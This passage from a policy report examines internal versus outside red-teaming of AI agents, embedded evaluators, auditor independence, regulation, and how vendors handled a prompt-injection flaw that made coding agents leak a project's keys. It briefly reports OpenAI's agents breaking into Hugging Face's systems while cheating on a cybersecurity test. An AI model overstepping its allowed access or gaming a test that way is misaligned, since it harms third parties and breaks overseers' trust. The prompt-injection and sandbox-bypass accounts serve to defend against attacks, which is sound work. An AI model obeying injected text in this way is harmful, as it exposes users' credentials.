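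Anthropic had also given the testers its architecture details and its list of documented vulnerabilities. The testers had little reason to report flaws already on the list, so their findings were more likely to be new to the company. This evidence is indirect, and Anthropic hasn't published the list or the number of new flaws. But it is stronger than the evidence from a contest whose entrants don't know what staff have already found.

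### When staff find what outsiders missed

Internal testing can also find flaws that outsiders have not reported. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker that the company uses against the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful attempts. The attacker tries an injection in simulation, gets information about how the agent would respond, and revises the injection. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said this produced new strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports".

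OpenAI later tested another automated attacker, its internal tool GPT-Red, on a copy of the concealment contest. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This is close to a direct comparison between an internal tool and people.

The margin may mean less than it seems to. GPT-5.1 joined the original contest only for the second of its two main waves, so if OpenAI took its human figure from there, people had less time to work on that model. Software can also make far more attempts than a volunteer. And the comparison is between software and people, but outside firms can use software too. Gray Swan, for example, sells an automated attacker called Shade.

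Still, the GPT-Red result weakens any case for outside testing that rests on human ingenuity. People together beat the automated search in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, but GPT-Red beat people. The two studies used different scenarios and rules. If attack software keeps improving, though, outsiders may add less by inventing injections and more by noticing harms that nobody directed the software to find, because software such as GPT-Red works towards goals that someone else has specified.

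### What the system cards report

A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with the model. If a card listed separately what staff and outside testers had found in the same agent, readers could compare the findings, but recent cards divide results in other ways.

Anthropic's card of February 2026, for example, puts an external benchmark for tool use under one heading and tests with adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing under another. These headings don't necessarily separate outside testing from inside testing. In Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.8, the adaptive attacker for coding was Gray Swan's Shade tool, according to VentureBeat, so Anthropic was publishing results that depended on an outside firm's software.

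The developer was also involved in the outside benchmark. According to *Gray Swan*, a summary of the firm's role in testing Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic together corrected errors in how the benchmark graded attacks. Correcting them was right, and Anthropic's staff were well placed to spot mistakes. But readers who see the word "external" may assume that the developer had no part in producing the score.

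Outside testers sometimes publish measurements that a lab's system card lacks. The testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card has no equivalent figures, but OpenAI's staff may have run the same kind of test and not published the results.

### How to find out who misses what

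A lab could get much better evidence by comparing the flaws its staff find in an agent with the flaws outsiders find. If staff find 40, outsiders find 30, and 20 of these are the same, then the outsiders found 10 flaws that staff missed and missed 20 that staff found.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither group found. Outsiders found half of the flaws on the staff list. If the two groups searched independently, outsiders probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total would be around 60. Together the groups found 50, which leaves about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

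The estimate will usually be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws. It also works only if outsiders search without seeing the list of flaws that staff found. Anthropic gave government testers its list so that they wouldn't search blindly, which probably saved them a lot of time but meant the overlap couldn't be used for an estimate. A lab could withhold the list for the first week or two, then share it.

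Comparing raw counts would be misleading if one group found mostly trivial flaws. Anthropic points out that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Two labs, or two teams at one lab, could count the same findings differently.

Testing whether a separate process finds more than a joint one would take a different experiment. A lab could randomly assign testers of similar skill to two groups, giving both the same agent and the same number of paid hours. One group would work alongside staff and see internal documents, while the other would work alone and choose its own targets. Judges who didn't know which group had sent each report would count the distinct, serious flaws. The experiment would be expensive, and the lab might need several rounds to tell a real difference from luck.

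Until someone runs a trial like that, the UK AISI campaign is weak evidence that joint work finds more flaws, because inside access let the testers find flaws that most people couldn't reach. But flaws that require inside access are less urgent than those anyone with an email account can reach. A separate group might find fewer flaws overall but more of the ones that attackers would use first.

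## Should outside testing of agents be separate from inside testing?

Without a trial comparing separate and joint testing, labs have to choose on weaker grounds, mostly arguments about incentives, access and cost. Some of these arguments support one kind of separation but count against another, so the choice depends on what exactly a lab would separate.

### Five things a lab can separate

- People: outsiders do the testing, without staff working alongside them.
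- Intake of reports: someone outside the lab receives the findings and decides which are valid.
- Scope: the testers choose what to attack.
- Budget and reporting line: the testers' money comes from somewhere other than the lab, or at least other than the team that built the agent, and they answer to someone other than that team.
- Right to publish: the testers can release their findings without the lab's approval.

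In many arrangements, the testers come from outside but little else about the testing is separate. Microsoft's alliance extends its internal red team, and the alliance's specialists join testing that Microsoft runs. Microsoft writes that outside expertise is "in many cases" essential to red-teaming, but it evidently doesn't think outsiders need to control the process. The university labs have more freedom because the gifts they receive come without conditions.

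OpenAI has two separate public bounties, but its own staff triage the reports for both, so neither is separate from the company. CyberScoop thought OpenAI might be exploring a separate process for agents, and that process could work the same way.

Gray Swan's contests separate testing further from the labs. The host collects the attacks, and the organisers published results for several companies' models side by side. Labs helped sponsor the contests, but because several did, no single lab could easily have hidden a bad result.

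A government institute has its own staff and public money, so its testers don't need a lab's fee, but they do need the lab's cooperation. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary, which presumably means a lab could withdraw. The institutes have also left much of the publishing to the companies, as CAISI did with the ChatGPT Agent flaws.

### What has happened to the embedded evaluators

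Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. That summer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

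Anthropic was the first to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to the non-profit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

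Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. METR is in the third tier, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those of the second.

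OpenAI named four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and other accounts describe their work:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope.
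- Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such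 assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

The four OpenAI assessments mainly examine whether models might misbehave of their own accord, or whether the company would notice if they did. None sets out to test whether a stranger's email can hijack a customer's agent, which leaves a further gap in agent security. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, may come closer because it includes adversarial testing, but Anthropic hasn't said that this will cover prompt injection.

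The main arrangements compare roughly as follows. "Yes" means separate from the lab.

| Arrangement | People | Intake | Scope | Budget and reporting line | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's specialist network | Yes | No | No | No | Not announced |
| OpenAI's two bounties | Yes | No | No | No | Subject to OpenAI's rules |
| Gray Swan's contests | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, since labs were among the sponsors | Yes, for the organisers |
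| Government institutes | Yes | Partly | Agreed with the lab | Yes | Partly |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with some material off limits | Mostly | Yes, after redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes | Mostly | Agreed with the lab | Varies | Mostly, after redactions |

### How much is a right to publish worth?

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote. Readers of such a report can't tell whether its tone is entirely the evaluator's.

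METR had more freedom in November, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It could share its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

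Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgement where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement, but they still can't follow much of the reasoning themselves.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a different restriction. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This seems a useful protection, since a report with several refusals would look bad for OpenAI, but the public still wouldn't learn about the monitor.

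Labs should find it easier to let people publish about agent security than about training methods, because a working injection is mostly dangerous until the developer fixes it, while a training secret may stay valuable for years. Google is already moving toward publication with its conventional bounties. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 will generally become public automatically, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

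### The case for a dedicated process

People who work for a lab have reasons not to find a serious flaw just before a launch. They may own shares in the company, and the flaw could delay a product their colleagues have spent months on. An outside tester with separate funding has less to lose by finding one.

But outsiders have conflicts of interest too. AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a checklist question on whether evaluators work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, could truthfully answer no. One member of METR's team on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No".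 Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures page, so METR seems to have volunteered the fact. Many journals require much more disclosure. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

He also argues that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator may fear that the lab won't invite it back after a harsh report. At least one case points the other way. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's use of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic again. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's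 July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

So an evaluator can criticise a lab and continue working with it. But METR is unusually prominent, so dropping it would attract attention. A small firm that sells red-teaming has more reason to worry about losing the lab's business. Nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make. The conflict of interest is therefore a fairly good reason to give outside testers separate funding and an independent right to publish. Replacing staff with contractors who depend on the same manager's budget would do little to reduce the conflict.

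Colleagues also tend to share blind spots. The people who designed a mail agent's permission screen have assumptions about how customers use it, and their red team has probably picked up the same assumptions in the same meetings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' different perspective and specialised knowledge help them think of new ways to probe a system.

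However, outsiders also have blind spots, which employees can correct. Von Arx wants evaluators to interview staff for this reason: "They tell you what you're missing." Keeping the two groups apart throughout would prevent this. There are also few outside testers. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods at one company may well recur at the other. Labs would get more variety from several groups with different backgrounds than from one permanent outside team, however independent.

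A more practical argument for a dedicated process is that testing agents takes specific skills, and labs' criteria for choosing outsiders rarely mention the ability to hijack agents. Agent tests are also hard to set up. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation that affect the result. A dedicated process could recruit people who know how to handle these difficulties and give them suitable tools.

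A lab could get most of this benefit by adding such people to its existing programme. It might do better that way, because some attacks need both kinds of knowledge. If a hijacked AI laboratory assistant orders a dangerous chemical, a security specialist can explain how the attacker took control but might not recognise the chemical. CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent also drew on a mixture of skills, which is another reason not to separate outside and inside testing too strictly. The need for different skills is a reason to hire different people, but it doesn't determine who should receive their reports.

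The last argument for a dedicated process is that agents keep changing after release. A developer may replace the model, add a connector or relax a permission, so a safe result from March may no longer apply in June. If a company updates an agent every two weeks, an annual test covers only one of that year's 26 versions, and quarterly tests cover four.

Insiders are currently better placed to test continuously. OpenAI already runs an automated attacker against its browser agent, while most of the outside engagements are short. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's about six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027. Bounties stay open all year, but they don't guarantee that anyone will look at a particular update.

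A standing outside team could keep a private collection of attacks and run it against every new version of the agent. The lab would learn which kinds of attack worked but wouldn't see the whole collection, so it couldn't simply train the agent to recognise those examples. Running the collection would probably cost much less than a full campaign every fortnight. It would miss new types of attack, so people would still have to add to the collection.

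### The case against it

Inside testers know how the system works and can read its code, inspect its logs and ask the engineer who wrote a connector why it behaves oddly. They can also fix the problems they find, while outside testers can only recommend fixes.

Labs can give outsiders some of this knowledge without making them staff, as Anthropic has done with METR. Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR, but testers may not need it to test for hijacking. They would benefit more from knowing which tools an agent has, what those tools are permitted to do, and how the software labels untrusted text. Testing without inside knowledge is also valuable, because most attackers don't have any. A tester who can't repair a flaw can still find it and check that the developer's fix works.

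Sharing a powerful model with outside testers creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. Every extra organisation that runs them needs secure computers and people who know how to monitor the model. This is a good reason not to send unreleased models to many small groups, but a weaker reason to keep the work in-house, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under OpenAI's own control.

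Two processes can also duplicate work. In the earlier example of overlapping searches, the company would have 70 reports about 50 flaws, and if the two groups kept separate records, engineers might investigate the 20 shared flaws twice. Google says it already receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

Separate inboxes for agent flaws and ordinary security flaws make it easier to lose a report, which would be worse than checking it twice. For example, an outsider might report that an email made an agent send a bank statement to a stranger. If the agent team thinks the mail connector is at fault and the connector team thinks the model is, each might close the report believing the other is handling it.

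It is best for inside and outside testers to file their reports in one shared record, even when their people and money are separate. Each report would have a named owner until someone fixed the flaw or explained why it needed no repair. If both groups found the same flaw, the lab would only need to fix it once. An outside body could keep a copy of the record and review a sample of the closed reports, so the lab couldn't quietly dismiss an embarrassing one.

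Outside testers often test late and with less access than internal testers. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

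This criticism is about how labs treat outside testers, which labs could change. A contract could guarantee the testers a few days with the final version before launch. If experts needed only six hours to find the original jailbreak, a short retest seems worthwhile to avoid releasing a faulty safeguard. Retesting would delay some products, and testers might find another flaw that restarted the process. A company could avoid both by finishing the final version earlier.

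The embedded assessments may help with the timing, since Apollo and METR will see training checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model). But a checkpoint lacks the finished agent's tools, so anyone testing for hijacking would still need to test again once the agent is complete.

### Proposals for outside auditing

The best-known academic case for more outside testing is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues (2025). They argue that flaw reporting is far less developed in AI than in software security, and they propose three changes. Researchers would use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would open broad disclosure programmes that give researchers legal protection. New infrastructure would pass reports of a flaw to everyone it might affect, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' systems.

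Under the third proposal, individual labs would no longer handle all reports of flaws themselves. This suits agent hijacking especially well, since one family of attacks in the concealment contest worked on nine models. If someone reports such an attack to only one company, other developers may not hear about it until much later. Longpre and colleagues do not ask labs to give up internal testing, and much of what they want could exist alongside a joint testing team, as long as people outside the team could also report flaws.

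More recent proposals focus on what evaluators can do inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It names three priorities: how developers monitor the agents they use internally, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. The second priority is closer to agent security than anything OpenAI has announced for its four assessors. But it covers agents used inside the lab, so a customer's email assistant would need a separate assessment.

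Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This could work well for agents if the developer makes the claims precise enough. "Our mail assistant is secure" is almost impossible to test, but an outsider could test the claim that no message from an unknown sender can make the assistant forward an attachment without asking, and one successful attack would disprove it. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions.

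In October METR proposed that developers should permit private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. OpenAI's November terms meet some of these conditions. But the rule that evaluators must ask OpenAI to confirm what employees say may make employees hesitate to mention problems in private interviews.

### Who should pay the auditor?

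The company being tested can pay the outside tester, as it would pay a financial auditor. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps people with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules address the obvious conflicts of interest but can't remove a tester's wish for repeat business.

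Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a lab and expects four more years of work. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, the report would cost the auditor an average of $1 million in future revenue. A fixed fee for the report doesn't prevent this loss, because the money would come from later contracts.

Other business between a lab and its evaluator can make the problem worse. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies also have a joint business group. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet this standard because it is so large, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.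 A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, as Bak-Coleman notes. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Neither tie proves bias, and it is hard to tell which company Goodfire had more reason to please.

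Donors could pay for outside testing instead of labs. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, though they would still need access. Bak-Coleman objects that donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and he traces many of the Forum's financial ties to billionaires and their foundations. Donations may also be an unreliable way to fund testing that has to continue for years. Governments already fund their own institutes, but may not want to test every mail assistant on the market.

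A better arrangement would be for labs to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the auditors. The labs would still pay to have their products checked, but an auditor could write a harsh report without risking its next contract. Deciding who runs the fund and how much each lab contributes would take some work. But who chooses the auditors matters at least as much as who pays them, and Reuters reports that experts are already worried about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

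### What does the law require?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments. Legislation in Europe and the United States is more specific, though not about agents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe for the risk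 in question. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find any, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means people using a model to attack computer systems, whereas an email that hijacks someone's agent is an attack on a system built around a model. Such an email would matter under the code mainly if it contributed to one of these large-scale risks, and the hidden deadline email almost certainly wouldn't.

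Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike the current arrangements, these would be regular, and developers couldn't simply decide to stop them. But an auditor may compare a company's records with its safety commitments and never try to break a product. The law doesn't specifically require anyone to red-team an agent, and one audit a year would miss many updates.

As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would make people who carry out legally required AI audits enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct. This would make it easier to identify auditors and report misconduct. The bill would not itself require any developer to have an audit.

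California's SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers that met their standards. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits as an incentive. A certifying organisation could require tests for agent hijacking, but it could also focus on other risks, and developers that disliked its standard would not have to apply.

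None of these measures specifically requires outside testing of agent security. A company could follow the EU code, pass its Illinois audit and hire only auditors enrolled in California without any outsider testing its mail assistant with a malicious email.

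## What happens after an outsider reports a flaw?

After an outsider reports a flaw in an agent, the vendor decides how to repair it, what to pay, and whether to warn anyone. Security researcher Aonan Guan reported essentially the same prompt injection to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and received three quite different responses. He published his findings on 15 April 2026, about six months after his first report.

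### One kind of attack, three vendors

The affected products were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three can run in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. An outsider could use prompt injection to make the agents leak a project's keys and access tokens, which work much like passwords. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent first. He then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces his post.

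| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | October 2025 | Probably October 2025 | Probably February 2026 |
| First response | Accepted the report and rated it critical | Accepted the report | Closed the report, then reopened it |
| Change | Blocked one tool and added a warning to the documentation | Added instructions to the agent's system prompt, probably by November 2025 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
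| Award | $100, in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, in March 2026 |
| CVE or public advisory by 15 April 2026 | None | None | None |

The dates of Anthropic's steps and of GitHub's payment come from The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The dates marked "probably" come from VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a blog post with no named author, so they are less certain. The Next Web called Google's award undisclosed, but Guan's post gives the figure.

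Anthropic first rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. It then asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised the score to 9.4 and paid $100.

That looks even stranger compared with how Anthropic handled a different flaw in one of its GitHub agents, which the researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported in January 2026. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, rated it 7.8 and paid $4,800, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Anthropic paid 48 times as much for RyotaK's flaw even though it had the lower score.

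This is probably because a CVSS score measures how much damage an attack could do, while a bounty also depends on how badly the vendor thinks its product failed. RyotaK had found a way around a protection. Anthropic told Guan that its review agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so in the company's view he had shown the agent failing at something Anthropic never promised it would do.

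The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 fit this reading. They set a $100 award for documentation changes and class most flaws in Anthropic's GitHub agents as "non-core". If similar rules applied in November 2025, Guan received the standard payment for a documentation change. But Anthropic also changed the software, so $100 seems low even under those rules.

GitHub closed Guan's report as "Informative", a label for reports that call for no immediate action. According to Guan, GitHub said the problem was a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and that it couldn't reproduce it. He replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", and paid him $500 for prompting useful internal discussions. The payment depended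 on Guan's persistence and his ability to read the code.

### The vendors' side

All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. They had some reason not to treat the problem as an ordinary bug, since these agents are partly meant to read text from strangers, and Guan himself wrote that the injection "is not a bug". Some of the exposure also depended on how customers set up their projects. GitHub Actions withholds secrets by default when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project, but some projects override this.

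A CVE doesn't suit this kind of flaw very well either. Users generally look up a CVE to find out which version to install, which helps little if the newest version is only slightly safer than the old one. Publishing that fact in an advisory would also show attackers where to look. The Next Web points out that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents.

These arguments explain the limited repairs better than they explain the silence. A thief with a stolen token can do the same damage however the token leaked. Labs can use an advisory to tell users to reduce an agent's permissions even when no version is completely safe. Anthropic had a warning to give and added it to its documentation, but people who had already installed the agent had little reason to read the documentation again.

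GitHub has been much more open about a conventional flaw than about the Copilot problem. On 4 March 2026, the security company Wiz reported that attackers could run their own code on GitHub's systems. GitHub confirmed the flaw and repaired its website in under two hours, and later described the episode in *Securing the git push pipeline*. The Copilot problem had no two-hour repair, so the difference in speed is understandable, but GitHub could have published a warning without a complete repair.

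### Do flaws in agents get CVEs now?

Some flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code had CVEs before the criticism in April. Several coding-agent flaws that became public later in 2026 reportedly have them too, but that doesn't necessarily mean the criticism changed vendors' habits. In February, The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) reported on three flaws that the security company Check Point had found. Two had CVEs, and Anthropic had published an advisory for at least one of them. The third had no CVE, although it had the same severity score, 8.7, as one of the other two.

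Another entry from February suggests what qualifies for a CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), a page in a public advisory database, describes a flaw that let commands run without the user's approval. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text to the model, so prompt injection was one likely route, but the CVE was for the broken approval check. In Guan's case, no such check had failed, because the agent obeyed a stranger's text using tools it already had permission to use.

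Users don't always hear about flaws, even flaws in the controls. In May, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* described two flaws in the part of Claude Code that limits which websites the agent can contact. Because of the first, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it from 20 October to 26 November 2025. This flaw did get a CVE, but the entry named a software library inside Claude Code, not Claude Code itself. Guan argued that most users had never heard of the library, so they couldn't have known that their protection had been off for 37 days.

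Guan reported the second flaw himself, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate without assigning a CVE. The company told SecurityWeek that it had published the repair on 27 March 2026 and shipped it on 31 March, three days before his report. That is a good answer to any complaint about credit or payment, but not to his complaint about warning users, because by his account the flaw had been in the product since October.

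Reports from later in the year are also mixed. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Novee Security presented flaws that let outsiders trigger Claude Code in projects where they had no access rights. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed, according to the journalist 송 (2026) in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*. In November, rulestack's blog post *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (2026) described a Claude Code flaw on Apple computers and gave its number as CVE-2026-88968. A blog post is weaker evidence than an official advisory, but a CVE number would fit the earlier pattern, because the flaw concerns the limits on which files the agent can edit.

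So Anthropic had begun to accept CVEs for failed controls before April, but there is little sign that vendors now assign CVEs to prompt injections themselves. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure and security community, so its practices may change further.

### Who should warn people on older versions?

Many projects "pin" the tools they use, so they stay on one version until someone deliberately changes it. Pinning is often sensible. The flaw RyotaK reported could have let an attacker poison an Anthropic tool that thousands of projects download, and a project pinned to an earlier version would not have picked up the poisoned one. But pinned projects also miss fixes, and security scanners won't flag the old version if its flaw has no CVE.

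The vendor seems the right party to give the warning, because it knows which versions have the flaw and often has a way to reach customers. A finder can publish a post, as Guan did, but can't expect every maintainer to see it.

The warning can be short. The advisory for CVE-2026-24887 names the kind of flaw, credits the finder, and says that users with automatic updates already have the fix and those who update manually should install the latest version. A similar notice about the review agent in November 2025 would have reached users five months before Guan's post, and it needn't have included a working attack.

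When a service runs only on the vendor's computers, the vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Customers may still want to know about the flaw, since someone could have used it before the fix. For example, a project's maintainers can replace keys that may have leaked, but if nobody tells them about the leak, a thief can keep using the old keys.

### When is a flaw fixed?

Anthropic blocked a tool that the reported attack relied on. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle and an attacker would only need to adapt it, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Google instructed its agent to be more careful but left the same tools available. Each company addressed the attack reported to it, but the agents still read text from strangers while having access to powerful tools.

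A vendor could test a repair by trying new versions of the attack, but if those attempts fail, a weak repair can look complete. A real attacker can make far more attempts and will choose them more cleverly.

Restricting what an agent can access is more reliable. A review agent that has no access to a project's keys can't leak them, however badly it misreads a stranger's text. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires. This makes some agents less useful, and customers often set the permissions themselves. But an outsider can check whether an agent still has the keys much more easily than whether it will resist every possible malicious text.

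Conventional flaws can also survive a first repair. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reported a flaw that Anthropic rated 8.7. After Anthropic patched it, researchers at Noma Labs found a way around the patch, and the company released a fuller repair. That second repair depended on the finders testing the first one. Vendors could encourage such testing by paying for retests.

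A lab can also fix a flaw in one product but not in another. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) describes a researcher's claim that Claude Code's approval window can show a misleading file location. Anthropic reportedly closed the report as "informative." It strengthened the command-line version, but the researcher said the extension for the VS Code editor still had the problem in November.

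It would help if vendors said more than "resolved" when they close a report. They could state which products and versions they changed, whether they blocked one attack or removed the agent's ability that the attack relied on, and which similar attacks they expect to keep working. Some vendors would find the last item embarrassing, but customers need it to decide how much to trust the agent.

### Who tells the other vendors?

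After succeeding against Anthropic's agent, Guan and his colleagues tested competing agents themselves and reported what they found. If VibecodedThis has the dates right, GitHub heard about the problem roughly four months after Anthropic did. Nothing suggests that Anthropic passed the report on, and it may not have known that GitHub's agent was vulnerable.

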